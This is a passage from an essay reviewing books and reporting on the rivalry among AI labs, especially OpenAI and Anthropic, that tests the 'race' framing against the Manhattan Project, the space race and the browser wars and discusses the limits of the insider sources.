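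Anthropic's later history also supports the structural view. In a memo during his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote that the ideal AI company would be 75% devoted to the public good and 25% to the market. Anthropic began as a safety research lab without plans for commercial products, but it now sells models to businesses, rents chips under very large contracts and has public shareholders. Its leaders were different from OpenAI's but had the same need for compute, and they ended up doing much of what OpenAI does. DeepMind never had a comparable split, yet it also had to compete on products. Anthropic exists, and started when it did, because of personal distrust, but much of its behavior since then comes from the cost of frontier models.

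Hao goes further and plays down the disagreement itself, arguing that the people who feared AI and those who wanted to build it faster were "preaching from the same bible". Both treated AGI as almost inevitable and thought their own side should control it. She also points out that scaling laws and reinforcement learning from human feedback began as safety projects at OpenAI before they made its products successful. Her argument explains why people who feared AI would found another frontier lab, but it understates how differently the labs can handle a dangerous model.

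### Is it a race?

Olson, Hagey and Roose all use the word "race" in their subtitles, and Mallaby calls one chapter "RaceGPT". In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, writing mainly about countries, warned that such language can be dangerous even if nobody is racing yet. Officials who believe a rival is racing have a reason to spend more, share less and treat caution as a way of losing. When the rival notices, it has a reason to do the same, so talk of a race helps to start one. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh distinguished this danger from those of an actual race, such as neglected safety or conflict, and from the danger of the winner gaining too much power.

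The Cold War "missile gap" shows how this can happen. In the late 1950s, American politicians claimed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961, American intelligence had concluded from satellite photographs that the Soviet Union had very few, but the United States went on to build about a thousand Minuteman missiles.

Some people have good reason to call the rivalry a "race", because labs do act on fear of their rivals. OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT after hearing rumours about Claude. Avoiding the word would not have removed that fear, and a government that refused to talk about racing might overlook a real danger. The release supports part of Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's argument, because OpenAI reacted to what it thought Anthropic might do. But OpenAI rushed because it feared a specific competitor with a real product, and there is no evidence that general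 talk of an AI race caused the rush.

The word "race" is more misleading about how the competition ends. Runners share a finish line, and the first to cross it wins, but labs disagree about what AGI is, and a lab in second place can still earn billions of dollars. Automating research first would be something like a finish line if it put a lab permanently ahead, as some researchers expect. People who say "race" often take this forecast for granted, as in Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins."

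### The bomb, the Moon and the browser

Amodei himself draws a comparison with the atomic bomb. Roose told CBS News, in *Kevin Roose on AI*, that Amodei's scientific hero is Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Szilard first tried to keep the research secret, then urged the American government to build a bomb before the Nazis could. Roose thinks Amodei sincerely believes that responsible people must build AI first.

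Unlike the Manhattan Project, AI development has no single government in charge, no wartime enemy and no unmistakable test of success. The phrase "Oppenheimer with Equity" in the title of ChinaTalk's *Kevin Roose on the AGI Believers* points to another difference. Many AI researchers become richer if their lab grows, while the physicists who built the bomb owned no shares in the project.

The end of Szilard's story also fits Amodei's argument less well, because the people who start a project out of fear may be unable to stop it once the reason for the fear has gone. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the Manhattan Project continued, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left it on grounds of conscience. In July 1945 Szilard organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender,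 but the petition did not prevent the bombings.

The space race had a clear public goal. After Americans walked on the Moon in 1969, the government could cut spending because it had won and few customers were paying for the flights. When an AI lab reaches a new level of capability, it has customers who want the next one. The space race is a more useful comparison for thinking about pauses. After a fire killed three astronauts in January 1967, NASA flew no crews for 20 months and still reached the Moon first. The Soviet Union stopped crewed flights for 18 months after a fatal accident that April. Each program answered to one government, which could bear the delay without losing customers to the other.

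The New York Times preferred commercial comparisons, to Netscape and Microsoft in the 1990s and to Uber and Lyft. Like AI labs, the browser companies released products quickly and fought for users. But Microsoft controlled Windows, which ran on most personal computers, and could include its browser for free. No AI lab has that much control over how people reach its rivals, although Google comes closest through Android and its search engine. Microsoft could also supply its browser to each new user at almost no cost, while every answer from an AI model uses computing power. And nobody expected a browser to help design its successor or to put humanity at risk. The commercial comparison is therefore useful for understanding prices and launch dates, but much less useful for understanding the decisions that worry safety researchers.

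### What the sources can't settle

Most of the inside accounts depend on anonymous sources. Reuters cites four for the rush to release ChatGPT, and Roose cites five for the plan to sell AGI. Two people who were present when a plan was discussed provide better evidence than five who heard about it from the same colleague, but readers cannot tell which kind of source these are. Many insiders also own shares in one of the companies. Anthropic benefits if people believe its founders left OpenAI over safety, while OpenAI benefits if people believe the founders left over status.

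A company can also influence what an author sees by choosing who may sit in on its meetings, even if it never asks for changes to the text. When a subject declines an interview, that leaves gaps too. Amodei declined to be interviewed for a long New York Times profile in November, according to 凤凰网's *Claude创始人的魔幻半生* (2026), so former classmates and colleagues supplied much of the story. Publishers also have their own interests. The New York Times is suing OpenAI, while the owners of The Atlantic, The New Yorker and the Wall Street Journal have licensed their articles to OpenAI. Those three publications have still run some of the most damaging reports about Altman.

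Documents from the time are usually more reliable than memories, though the writer's purpose may have shaped what was recorded. The New Yorker relied partly on notes that Amodei took at OpenAI, and Roose says Amodei was recording occasions when he thought Altman had misled him. Such notes can establish a date or someone's wording, but a person collecting evidence against a colleague is unlikely to record the times the colleague kept his word.

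Court records have similar limits. Musk's lawsuit concerned whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose, so it produced many emails about the company's early years but much less about Google or Anthropic. Sutskever also had to testify about the memo he had written to persuade OpenAI's board to remove Altman. He said that much of its material came from Mira Murati, then the company's technology chief, and that he had not checked some of it with the people involved. Without this testimony, historians might have treated the memo as an independent source.

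All these authors also wrote before they could know how the competition would turn out, and each focused on whoever seemed important at the time. In 2021 Metz concentrated on Google and Facebook. In 2024 Olson presented OpenAI and DeepMind as the main rivals, and by 2026 journalists were treating Anthropic, rather than DeepMind, as OpenAI's main rival. Digitopoly points out that Mallaby could not have foreseen the rapid growth of coding assistants, which produced much of Anthropic's revenue and made the quarrel between Altman and Amodei seem central.
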